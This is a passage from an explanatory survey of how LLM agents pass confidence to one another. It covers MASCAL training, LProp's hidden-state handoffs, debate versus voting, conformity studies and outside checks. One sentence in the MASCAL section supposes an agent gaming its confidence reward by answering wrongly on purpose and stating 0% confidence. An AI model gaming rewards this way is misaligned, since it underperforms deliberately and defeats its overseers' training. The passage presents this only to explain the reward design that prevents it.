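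A confidence number also doesn't show what kind of doubt an agent has, as in the soundtrack example. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* argues that different kinds of doubt call for different responses, such as asking the user or searching again. Some debate systems already send more than a number. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that attach a confidence value to each response from those whose agents also report what they are still unsure about.

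The format of the handoff matters too, because words are easy to lose in a summary. In the earlier example, "Opened: 1859" lost its hedge because the table had no field for one. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compares five formats: a free summary, a short summary, a summary with an instruction to keep certain markers, a template with separate sections, and a structured form with a field for each kind of information. Its markers concern boundaries rather than doubt, but a developer could use the same formats to preserve a hedge.

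### How MASCAL produces a number

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents both to state a calibrated number and to use the one they receive. Their system, MASCAL, uses copies of Qwen3-8B in three arrangements:

- **Sequential handoff:** one agent answers the first part of a question, and a second agent uses that answer to finish the question.
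- **Report fusion:** two agents separately answer the same first part, and a third agent reads both reports and finishes the question.
- **Answer review:** one agent answers the whole question, and a second agent keeps or revises the answer.

The first two arrangements use questions that need facts from several documents. An untrained planner splits each question, and the agents search Wikipedia. In a sequential handoff, the sender gets one search and the receiver gets up to two. The reviewers work on logic and mathematics problems without search.

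Each report contains the sender's task, its answer, its supporting evidence or reasoning, and its confidence. To produce the confidence, the sender first writes an analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, without changing the answer. It then chooses between two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. MASCAL ignores the choice itself and reads the logits of the two tokens. If these are h and l, the confidence is

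c = 1/(1 + e^−(h − l)).

Equal logits give 50%, a lead of 2 for the high token gives 88%, and a lead of 1 for the low token gives 27%. The report format has no field for the written analysis, so the receiver learns how unsure the sender is but not why.

When a model writes its confidence as a number, such as "80", it samples those tokens with some randomness, and training can't adjust the number directly. Reading the logits avoids both problems. Fan and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its confidence. On logic problems, the written numbers had an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing, compared with 0.750 for the numbers read from the two tokens. On the mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.748 for the written numbers and 0.895 for those read from the tokens.

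### Three training signals and an extra weight

MASCAL trains its agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question eight times, and training favours the attempts with above-average rewards. Each agent learns from three signals:

1. A task reward of 1 for a right answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise. This reward affects only the reasoning, the searches and the answer.
2. A confidence reward of 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward affects only the written analysis.
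3. A calibration loss of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the model directly, without comparing attempts.

An agent that gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence gets a confidence reward of 0.10 and a calibration loss of 3.00. If it had stated 60%, the reward would be 0.64 and the loss 0.92. If the first two signals were not separated, an agent could get a perfect confidence reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

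The receiver needs further training to use the sender's confidence score. Fan and colleagues first train the sender on half the questions, then freeze it and have it write reports on the other half. The receiver trains on these reports, which contain the sender's real mistakes and confidence.

Most of what the receiver writes has nothing to do with the sender's confidence. To find the parts that do, MASCAL replaces the number in the report with a note that it is unavailable and recalculates the probability of every token the receiver wrote. If d is the change in a token's log-probability and s = tanh |d|, the token's weight in the task reward is

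1 + 0.5 (s − the average s in that attempt).

Suppose the receiver had a 60% chance of writing the token that starts a new search when it could see the sender's confidence, and a 20% chance when it couldn't. Then d is ln 3 and s is 0.8. If the average s is 0.1, the token's weight is 1.35, while a token unaffected by the sender's confidence has a weight of 0.95. The larger weight strengthens both rewards and penalties, so the receiver learns whether searching was good on that question, not that it should always search when confidence is low.

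### What the training added

Fan and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the question sets for each task.

| System | Sequential handoff | Report fusion | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained on the task | 50.5 | 50.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Several agents, trained on the task | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
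| The same, with calibration training | 53.3 | 56.2 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| The same, with the number in the report | 55.5 | 57.3 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| The same, with the extra weight (MASCAL) | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |

In sequential handoff, agents trained only on the task did worse than a single agent. The full system scored 11.5 percentage points higher than those agents, but half of that (5.8 points) came from calibration training alone. Passing on confidence added 2.2 points, and the extra weight added 3.6. The full system scored 6 points higher than a single agent with calibration training (53.0%), which is the fairest estimate of what the whole arrangement adds.

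The advantage also varied by question set. On MuSiQue, which the search agents trained on, the full system scored 49.3% and the single agent trained on the task scored 47.3%. Most of the average gain came from two sets the agents hadn't trained on, with leads of 8.3 points on HotpotQA and 15.3 on 2Wiki. This suggests that the training generalizes to new questions, though all three sets ask the same kind of question and the agents search Wikipedia for all of them.

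MASCAL also helped smaller models in sequential handoff, beating the version trained without confidence by 6.8 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 10.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Fan and colleagues also tested ConfMAD and the debate training of Zhu and colleagues. In mathematics review, ConfMAD scored 52.4% and the debate training 65.3%, both below the 72.9% of agents that shared no confidence. This comparison is probably unfair to ConfMAD, which corrects confidence scores afterwards and doesn't train the agents. An untrained system without confidence scored 60.2% in mathematics review and 41.5% in sequential handoff, compared with ConfMAD's 52.4% and 46.8%. ConfMAD therefore seems to have helped with search in sequential handoff and hurt mathematics review.

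### Does the receiver use the number?

This training may improve a system simply by making each agent better at its task, even if the receiver ignores the sender's confidence. Fan and colleagues therefore changed the confidence number at test time and kept the rest of the report the same. In one test they replaced the number with a note that it was unavailable, and in another with a random value.

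| Number in the report | Sequential handoff | Report fusion | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Hidden | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| Random | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

The receivers used the sender's stated confidence. When it was lower, they searched more, and reviewers revised more answers. The receivers' own confidence was less accurate without the real number. In sequential handoff, hiding the number worsened the Brier score of the final answers from 0.195 to 0.304.

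Hiding the confidence number lowered the score in sequential handoff by 9 points, but this drop overstates how much the number helps. The receiver had learned to rely on the number, so removing it at test time put the receiver in an unfamiliar situation. Agents that had calibration training but never sent a number scored 53.3%, 3.3 points better than MASCAL with its number hidden. Training agents to send and use the number therefore added about 5.7 points.

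The confidence number mattered much less in logic review. MASCAL was 2.7 points more accurate than the agents that never sent a number, but hiding the number lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Most of MASCAL's advantage must have come from something the reviewers learned during training, or from chance. A reviewer can read the whole solution and judge it directly, whereas the receiver in a sequential handoff sees only an answer and at most two supporting sentences.

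In mathematics review, random confidence scores did 4.3 points more harm than hidden ones. A reviewer without a score can fall back on checking the solution, but a false score can lead it to keep a wrong solution or revise a right one. If a system adds a confidence field to its reports, a careless figure there could therefore be worse than leaving the field empty.

Fan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from another result, which supports it less well. In report fusion, training without the calibration loss gave 51.8% accuracy, below the 54.8% of agents that shared no confidence. They infer that an uncalibrated signal can mislead a receiver more than no signal. But they describe removing the loss only from the receiver's training, so the senders' confidence scores should still have been calibrated. In sequential handoff and in both kinds of answer review, the same change left the system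 more accurate than agents that shared no confidence.

Neither intervention imitates an overconfident sender. Random numbers are too low about as often as too high, and they are unrelated to whether the answer is right. An overconfident sender might state 95% on everything, or 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. An experimenter could measure the damage such a sender does by raising every number in the reports by a fixed amount in log-odds, which would preserve their order. Swapping the real numbers between questions would be a cleaner test than using random values, because the receiver would see the usual range of numbers.

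### What happens over several handoffs

An agent late in a chain can be confident in its own step and still be wrong because of an earlier one. If B correctly finds who ruled Egypt in 1859, nothing in its search reveals that the question came from an earlier mistake. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) therefore criticizes existing uncertainty measures for treating each output as a separate prediction. Multiplying the confidence of each step doesn't solve the problem either because, as Lin and colleagues point out, errors are correlated across steps.

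To measure what happens to confidence in longer chains, Fan and colleagues took agents trained on two-step questions and gave them MuSiQue questions with three and four steps, which need two and three handoffs. The last column of the table, which isn't from their paper, shows the Brier score that a system as accurate as MASCAL would get by stating its average accuracy on every question.

| Question | Accuracy without confidence | Accuracy with MASCAL | Brier score without confidence | Brier score with MASCAL | Brier score of a constant figure |
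|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 32.4% | 37.9% | 0.521 | 0.190 | 0.235 |
| Four steps | 17.2% | 20.2% | 0.674 | 0.174 | 0.161 |

Without confidence training, miscalibration grew with the length of the chain. The Brier score of 0.674 on four-step questions is about what a system would get if it stated 90% confidence on every question and was right 17% of the time. Similarly, the score on three-step questions corresponds to about 87% confidence and 32% accuracy. The extra step made the agents much less accurate but apparently no less confident, as one would expect if each agent judged only its own part of the work.

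MASCAL's Brier score stayed low, and Fan and colleagues describe it as stable. But a low Brier score is easier to get when most answers are wrong, because a system can simply state low confidence. On four-step questions, a constant 20% would have scored 0.161, better than MASCAL's 0.174. MASCAL's confidence still ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.756, so the problem must have been the overall level of its confidence. That level was probably too high, because the agents had trained on questions that they got right much more often.

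Accuracy on four-step questions rose by only 3 points. Better confidence estimates can show a user that an answer is probably wrong without helping the system find the right one. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the final confidence to decide which two-step answers to recheck. In sequential handoff, searching again for the least confident 20% of answers raised accuracy by 0.74 points, a net gain of about one correct answer for every 27 rechecked. Rechecking a random 20% lowered accuracy by 0.17 points. The confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. In sequential handoff, report fusion and both kinds of answer review, the most confident fifth of the answers were right 86% to 97% of the time.

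All the agents in each system started from the same model, so the experiments don't show whether a receiver could use confidence scores from a different company's model. A receiver learns how to interpret a 70% from one frozen sender, so a developer who replaced the sender might have to retrain the receiver. The training also needs a right answer for every question, including one for the first agent's part. Many tasks that developers split among agents, such as writing a market analysis, have no single right answer. Fan and colleagues leave mixed models and open-ended tasks to future work.

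### Doubt in a model's internal representations

A confidence score reduces everything the sender was unsure about to one number. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* proposes passing on part of the sender's internal state instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. "Latent uncertainty" is the information about uncertainty that these states contain but the written output leaves out. It counts as useful only if it helps the receiver decide, for example, whether to trust the result, check it or ask the user.

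The proposal describes three ways to attach information about the sender's confidence to a handoff. A small trained model, called a probe, can turn the sender's hidden states into a risk score. A developer can also convert the hidden states into a few artificial tokens and add those tokens to the receiver's input. The most direct way is to pass some of the sender's internal states into the receiver, which preserves the most information but requires compatible models.

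The evidence comes from the earlier experiment with Qwen-1.5B. A predictor detected the sender's doubt best when it used the sender's hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.874. Probes of these states at three depths in the model worked better at the deeper layers.

This shows that hidden states contain signs of doubt that the tested score missed. A number could still pass them on, since the predictor's output is itself a number, and the AUROC measures how well that number ranks the questions. The sender could run the same predictor and write the result in its report, giving the receiver a signal with an AUROC of 0.874 in a few tokens. MASCAL does something similar when it reads confidence from two logits. The case for sending internal states therefore depends on what a receiver can do with them beyond detecting doubt.

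### Carrying the alternatives forward

Several of the same researchers then built a system to test this in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The sender passes on a set of candidate answers, each with a probability and 64 numbers that summarize the model's hidden state when it considers that answer. The receiver reads new evidence and updates the probabilities without seeing the text that the sender read.

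The update has two parts. If bᵢ is the inherited probability of candidate i and pᵢ is the probability that the new evidence alone would give it, the receiver first mixes them:

mᵢ = (1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ,

where α sets how much to rely on the new evidence. It then multiplies each mᵢ by e^rᵢ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small trained network chooses rᵢ from the candidate's 64 numbers and the new evidence. On yes-or-no questions, α is 0, so the network does all the revising. The language model itself doesn't change, and the same model plays sender and receiver.

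In one recorded example, the sender gave option D of a statistics question a probability of 91.6% and option B, the correct answer, 5.1%. After the receiver read a worked solution, B rose to 76.9% and D fell to 21.7%. After it read a check of that solution, B rose to 87.3%. Shi and colleagues chose this example afterwards to illustrate a success. A receiver with no inherited candidates might also have chosen B after reading the solution, so the example doesn't show that the inheritance helped.

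Their comparisons of different handoffs are better evidence. The table shows how many answers were right with Qwen3-8B when the receiver inherited different things.

| What the receiver inherited | BoolQ (1,000 yes-or-no questions) | StrategyQA (480 yes-or-no questions) | MMLU mathematics (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's answer, with no revision | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
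| A 128-token summary of the sender's evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Probabilities and internal representations (LProp) | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Revising answers using probabilities alone worked poorly, and on HotpotQA it gave slightly worse answers than not revising. But a short written summary did almost as well as the internal representations. LProp beat the summary by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, less than the margins of error of 2.3 to 4.0 points that Shi and colleagues give for LProp's main results. The advantage may still be real, because LProp was ahead on all four sets and a comparison on the same questions could detect smaller differences, but it is small for a method that needs access to the model's internals.

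LProp's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. It used 578 per BoolQ question, compared with 4,733 for a method that keeps written explanations in memory and has the agent reflect on them when it is unsure. Across all the tests, which also included Mistral-7B, LProp used 61% fewer tokens on average than that method. These figures don't include training LProp, which needs 512 to 4,096 labelled questions for each set. Shi and colleagues note that using fewer tokens doesn't translate directly into using less time or memory.

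LProp can recover the right answer only if it is among the sender's candidates. On BoolQ, where the questions are yes-or-no, the right answer is always a candidate, and LProp corrected 182 of the sender's 291 mistakes. On HotpotQA, where the sender produces up to four different answers, LProp corrected 21 of 267. The sender also assigns some probability to "other", which can indicate that none of the candidates fits but doesn't provide the missing answer. In the Suez example, LProp could switch from 1859 to 1869 only if A's candidates included 1869.

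### Objections to internal representations

Developers who use a model through a commercial interface usually can't read its hidden states, so they can't use latent uncertainty or LProp. MASCAL also needs access to the model, to train it and to read the two logits. But its output is a number in a text report, which any receiver can read, even one that hasn't learned to use the number well.

Passing confidence along is harder in systems that mix different models, because each model has its own internal representations, and the numbers that signal doubt in one may be meaningless in another. Shi and colleagues warn that even a new version of the same model may require refitting LProp's trained parts. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) tests a way to translate between models called Cache-to-Cache, in which a trained component converts one model's stored internal state into a form that another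 can use. All three pairs of models in that test come from the Qwen family. A system of five different models, each of which may report to any other, would need up to 20 such components.

An auditor can't read a hidden state either. If A had written "1859, but that may be when construction began", the auditor could see from the log why B checked the year, or that B ignored the warning. With a hidden state, the auditor sees only what B did. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* therefore recommends sending a readable summary alongside the hidden state. But the receiver might act on the hidden state while the auditor reads the summary, and the two may not express the same doubt.

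## Independent votes and outside checks as alternatives

Some remedies work even if agents don't know how sure they should be. A developer can have the agents vote before they read each other's answers, or check their claims against a test or a source.

### What debate adds to a vote

Most debates already produce the answers needed for a majority vote, because the agents answer separately before they read each other. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) used those first answers to find where the gain in Choi and colleagues' debates came from. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single agent scored 67.0%, a vote over five first answers 74.7%, and a two-round debate 71.5%. Debate's 4.5-point gain over a single agent therefore combines a gain of nearly 8 points from voting with a loss of about 3 from the discussion.

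Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these it did no better than sampling one agent several times. On average, multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate than sampled or budget-matched baselines. The audit didn't re-extract results from the papers that introduced the systems, which probably report larger gains.

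A vote over the first answers is also much cheaper than the debate. If K agents answer over T rounds and read only their peers' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the agent writes, as opposed to the prompt it reads. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, that is 10 + 10 = 20 answers, so the fair rival to this debate is a vote of 20.

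Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all agents have the same information and get no outside feedback, their messages can't contain any information about the right answer that the prompt lacks. The result assumes an ideal reader, so a real model may still benefit from extra reasoning. But it suggests that discussion helps most when agents hold different evidence. Even then, they have to share the evidence and use it. When each agent held part of the evidence, debate beat a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but it did worse than picking one of the four options at random.

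### Ten copies over three rounds

*The Cost of Consensus* tests whether agents benefit from reading each other's responses or just from a second try. Ten copies of one small model answered each question and revised their answers twice. In the debates, each agent read its nine peers' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence, with the most confident peers first. A vote then decided the final answer.

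In one control, self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer and the request to revise it. In the other, it also read reasoning about unrelated problems. Both ended in a vote of ten, so the isolated agents still had the benefit of voting.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after three rounds and the tokens used per question. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard covers subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

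| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
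| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate never beat self-correction, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. It did worse than the better control, and the difference was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, reasoning about other problems helped more than reasoning about the problem at hand, though the former may have demonstrated useful arithmetic.

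On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the questions, so a vote over them could not have scored higher than that. Revising alone brought the team to 61.0%. The prompt had limited first answers to about four lines, which left little room to work through the problem. A developer who relies on a vote should therefore let each agent finish its reasoning first.

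The experimenters also gave a single agent ten times the output allowance and told it to check its work. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent then scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, higher than a Qwen debate that used 17,401. They conclude that one agent with a larger output allowance does at least as well as a debate, but on GSM-Hard the single Qwen agent scored 43.5%, about 15 points lower than the debate.

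Debate did better than self-correction in some smaller tests of 100 questions each. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard when they debated and 50.0% when they revised alone. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard after debate, 87.0% after self-correction and 86.0% in the initial vote. Self-correction's lead also depended on the sampling settings. When the agents' answers were more random, Qwen scored 61.7% on MMLU-Hard with debate and 60.0% with self-correction.

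### Conformity, fragile reasoning and lost answers

*The Cost of Consensus* attributes debate's poor results to three separate causes.

One is conformity. The reported rate at which agents adopted the majority's answer reached 85.5% in the last round, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. But the appendices describe this rate as the share of all agents whose answer matches the majority's, including those that never changed their answer. Qwen's agents already agreed 87.2% of the time before reading each other's answers, so most of the 85.5% may not be conformity. The comparison with self-correction is better evidence of conformity. After three rounds, 90.1% of Qwen's agents agreed if they had debated, compared with 81.7% if they had worked alone.

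Another is that a longer prompt can disrupt an agent's reasoning. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers in the last round and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. They weren't following a majority, because agreement was lower than under self-correction. If harmful flips happen at a constant rate h and beneficial ones at a constant rate b, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the agents' accuracy moves towards

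b / (b + h)

from whichever side it starts. Ministral's rates give 13%, close to the 14.4% its individual agents scored. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, the formula gives 59%, and the agents scored 59.9%. Further rounds at these rates would change little.

The last cause is that the vote discards right answers. After debate, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the GSM-Hard questions, but the team chose it for only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. Such gaps also occur without debate. On MMLU-Hard, they were larger after self-correction for all three models (21.0 to 41.7 points) than after debate (13.7 to 24.3). With ten agents and four options, at least one agent is often right by luck. But debate did eliminate some right answers entirely. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent was right on 67.0% of the questions after self-correction, 14 points more than after debate.

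### Newer models argue but rarely switch

Newer models may be harder to sway. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three members, built from GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Before each turn, the experimenter told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

The instructions changed how much members reported agreeing with each other. Members strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. But they kept the same option from their first answer to their last turn in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. The few switches came mostly from members who strongly agreed with a peer's objection, although only 16 to 20 such cases occurred in each type of committee.

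If members seldom switch, a vote after the debate will usually match the vote before it, and most of any gain over a single member will come from combining votes. Qian did not compare the two votes, and the questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the switches that did happen were improvements. Many members probably agreed from the start and had no reason to switch.

### Reading fewer peers, hiding names and assigning a dissenter

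A debate uses fewer tokens when each agent reads fewer peers, but it doesn't necessarily become more accurate. When Qwen's agents in *The Cost of Consensus* read two random peers instead of nine, tokens on MMLU-Hard fell from 17,401 to 7,854 and accuracy stayed at 60.7%. Self-correction was still 6 points more accurate.

A script can also choose whose messages each agent reads. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents answer separately and groups those that give the same answer. Only the most confident member of each group, measured by average token probability, talks to the others. The system then drops the exchanges it predicts will help least. With Qwen2.5-14B, it took half as long to respond on average as an ordinary debate, with competitive accuracy. The system still needs a confidence figure, but the script uses that figure, so no agent has to interpret it.

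Running a debate only when the first votes are split would save more computation, but a split vote doesn't show whether debate will help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested a controller that used only three votes. It could identify questions where debate would do no harm, but not those where debate would help.

Hiding who wrote each message should remove the effect of uninformative labels, such as the group names in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. The benefit is probably limited, because Qu and colleagues found that an authority label had a smaller effect than agreement among peers, which stays visible when names are hidden. Anonymity also removes useful information. An agent that doesn't know who wrote each message can't discount two messages from copies of one model or trust a peer with a good record.

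A correct dissenter can make models less likely to adopt their peers' wrong answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers unanimously gave the same wrong answer, models adopted it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had solved alone, and on 71.0% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. One correct dissenter reduced these figures to 15.3% and 54.9%. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the improvement to what the dissenter said, not to the loss of unanimity.

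A developer who assigns a dissenter doesn't know which answer is right, so the dissenter will sometimes argue against a correct majority. The dissenter may also have little effect. When Qian privately told a member to oppose its peer, the peers disagreed far more often in words, but the opposed peer changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

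Prompts that make agents resist wrong peers usually make them resist right ones too. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that required an immediate answer. Each one that significantly increased models' resistance to wrong peers also significantly reduced how often they accepted corrections. A prompt telling models to reflect raised the share of right MMLU answers they kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

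Unlike the other prompts, asking models to reason before answering improved both measures on MMLU. Models kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On graduate-level science questions and factual recall, reasoning involved the same trade-off between the two as the other prompts. Reasoning probably helps when a model can work out the answer, because it then has more than its peers' opinions to go on.

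Training might work better than prompting. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on dialogues where they should sometimes resist persuasion and sometimes accept it. Models trained to do only one did badly at the other, while training on both improved both skills and made the models better debate partners.

Later work suggests that it is hard to train models both to correct wrong answers and to keep right ones. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) found that Qwen models mainly learned the first and Llama models mainly learned the second. The trained models still struggled to correct false beliefs confidently, and the paper's measure of confidence in such corrections fell from 0.584 to 0.207.

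### Checks against tests and sources

A test or source can supply information that no agent has, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's limit on debate doesn't apply to it. A program can run code, recalculate a growth rate or compare a figure with a company filing. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, a simple program with the correct figures caught more of the researcher's planted errors than GPT-4o did without sources.

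An outside check doesn't depend on how sure the agent was, but it covers only what it tests. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody anticipated. Verifying a growth rate doesn't confirm the writer's explanation for it. An agent that checks a claim against the misleading page it came from will confirm the error.

An orchestrator with too many claims to check should start with the ones that much of the report depends on and that the sending agents were least sure of. Agents that pass on their confidence with each claim can therefore help the orchestrator choose what to check.

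### Four premises behind passing confidence

The argument for passing confidence between agents depends on four claims:

1. Developers can make stated confidence track correctness.
2. They can make receivers give it the right weight.
3. Much of the harm comes from false confidence, not from errors that agents share.
4. The gain is larger than independent samples would give at the same cost.

Experiments with trained models support the claim that stated confidence can track correctness. After training, Zhu and colleagues' debaters and MASCAL's agents were both much better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. But these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on questions with known answers. Without such training, stated confidence can be almost unrelated to correctness. In *The Cost of Consensus*, 78.5% to 95.6% of first-round confidence scores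 were exactly 100, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.02 and 0.17. Debate weakened the relationship further. The gap between Qwen's confidence in right and wrong MMLU-Hard answers was 1.4 points after debate, compared with 4.2 after self-correction.

MASCAL also provides the best evidence that receivers can learn to use a confidence score, since its agents searched more when the sender was less sure. Untrained receivers respond less sensibly. Hussain and Nielbo's models followed wrong peers less often when the peers claimed to be certain (18.6% compared with 22.8% on MMLU, and 58.3% compared with 71.0% on SimpleQA). This helps when the peer is wrong, but it suggests that claiming certainty could also make receivers less likely to accept a correct answer. The experiment didn't test this, because only wrong peers claimed certainty. Developers can avoid the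 problem by using a script to weight the answers, as in a weighted vote, or to choose the exchanges, as *CONCAT* does.

How much of the harm comes from false confidence depends on how the agents are arranged. In debates, the evidence that it causes much of the harm is weak. Hussain and Nielbo's result, which held in at least 21 of 23 models on every dataset, contradicts the idea that sounding sure makes a wrong answer more persuasive. Becker and colleagues' misinformed agents spread their errors without sounding especially confident. Better confidence scores are also less useful when no agent has the right answer. In the first round on GSM-Hard, this was true for 43% of the questions with ten Ministral agents, 55% with Llama and 60% with Qwen. No weighting of those answers could have produced the right one, although calibrated scores could have warned the user.

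The case is stronger for handoffs, where the receiver has no answer of its own. MASCAL's agents did better when they sent and used a calibrated confidence score, so some of their earlier errors must have come from treating doubtful reports as reliable. Nobody has measured how much of the harm in real orchestrator systems comes from this mistake.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks, across 23 small models. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote over nine independent answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a reason. Under a fixed token budget, an agent that uses tokens to read its peers' output has fewer left for reasoning, so debate wins only if reading that output lets the agent solve problems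 that more reasoning wouldn't.

In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents debating for five rounds did better than a vote over ten single answers at inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state. Both methods used ten calls, but the debaters also had to read each other's messages, so they probably used more tokens. Theoretical results are also mixed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' model, in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged, with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

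These comparisons concern debate in general, and there is less evidence about systems that share confidence. ConfMAD has no such comparison, and Zhu and colleagues' trained debaters usually gained little over a vote that used much less compute. For a chain of tasks, the equivalent comparison would be with a single agent that uses the same compute to do the whole task several times and votes on the result.

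### Which remedy fits which arrangement

| Remedy | Where it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vote before any exchange | Majority votes and the first round of a debate | Several answers to the same question, in a form a script can compare |
| Reading fewer peers | Debates | Little, but it mainly saves tokens |
| Hiding names | Debates in which labels say nothing about accuracy | No need for the agents' track records |
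| Assigned dissenter | Debates about answers that agents can work out themselves | Receivers that judge the argument |
| Training to resist and accept persuasion | Debates and answer review | Access to the model and questions with known answers |
| Outside check | Any arrangement, especially handoffs | A test or a reliable source |
| Passing confidence | Handoffs with more claims than the receiver can check | A sender that is less sure when it is wrong |

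A script can tally multiple-choice answers but not free-form answers such as essays. For free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a simpler alternative to debate, in which another agent reads several independent answers and picks or combines them.

An orchestrator usually has no votes to count, because each worker does a different part of the task. In the Suez example, B could create a vote by sending the date to three workers, but doing this for every part of a five-part task would take 15 workers instead of five. It makes more sense to do this only for claims that much of the report depends on. Even then, three copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

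Looking up the date takes less work and is better, since B can compare A's answer with an encyclopedia. B can't check every part of a report this way. For example, no source can settle whether Egypt would have been richer without the canal, and several workers may share the same assumptions. B can still send the question to workers that use different models and report where their answers differ.
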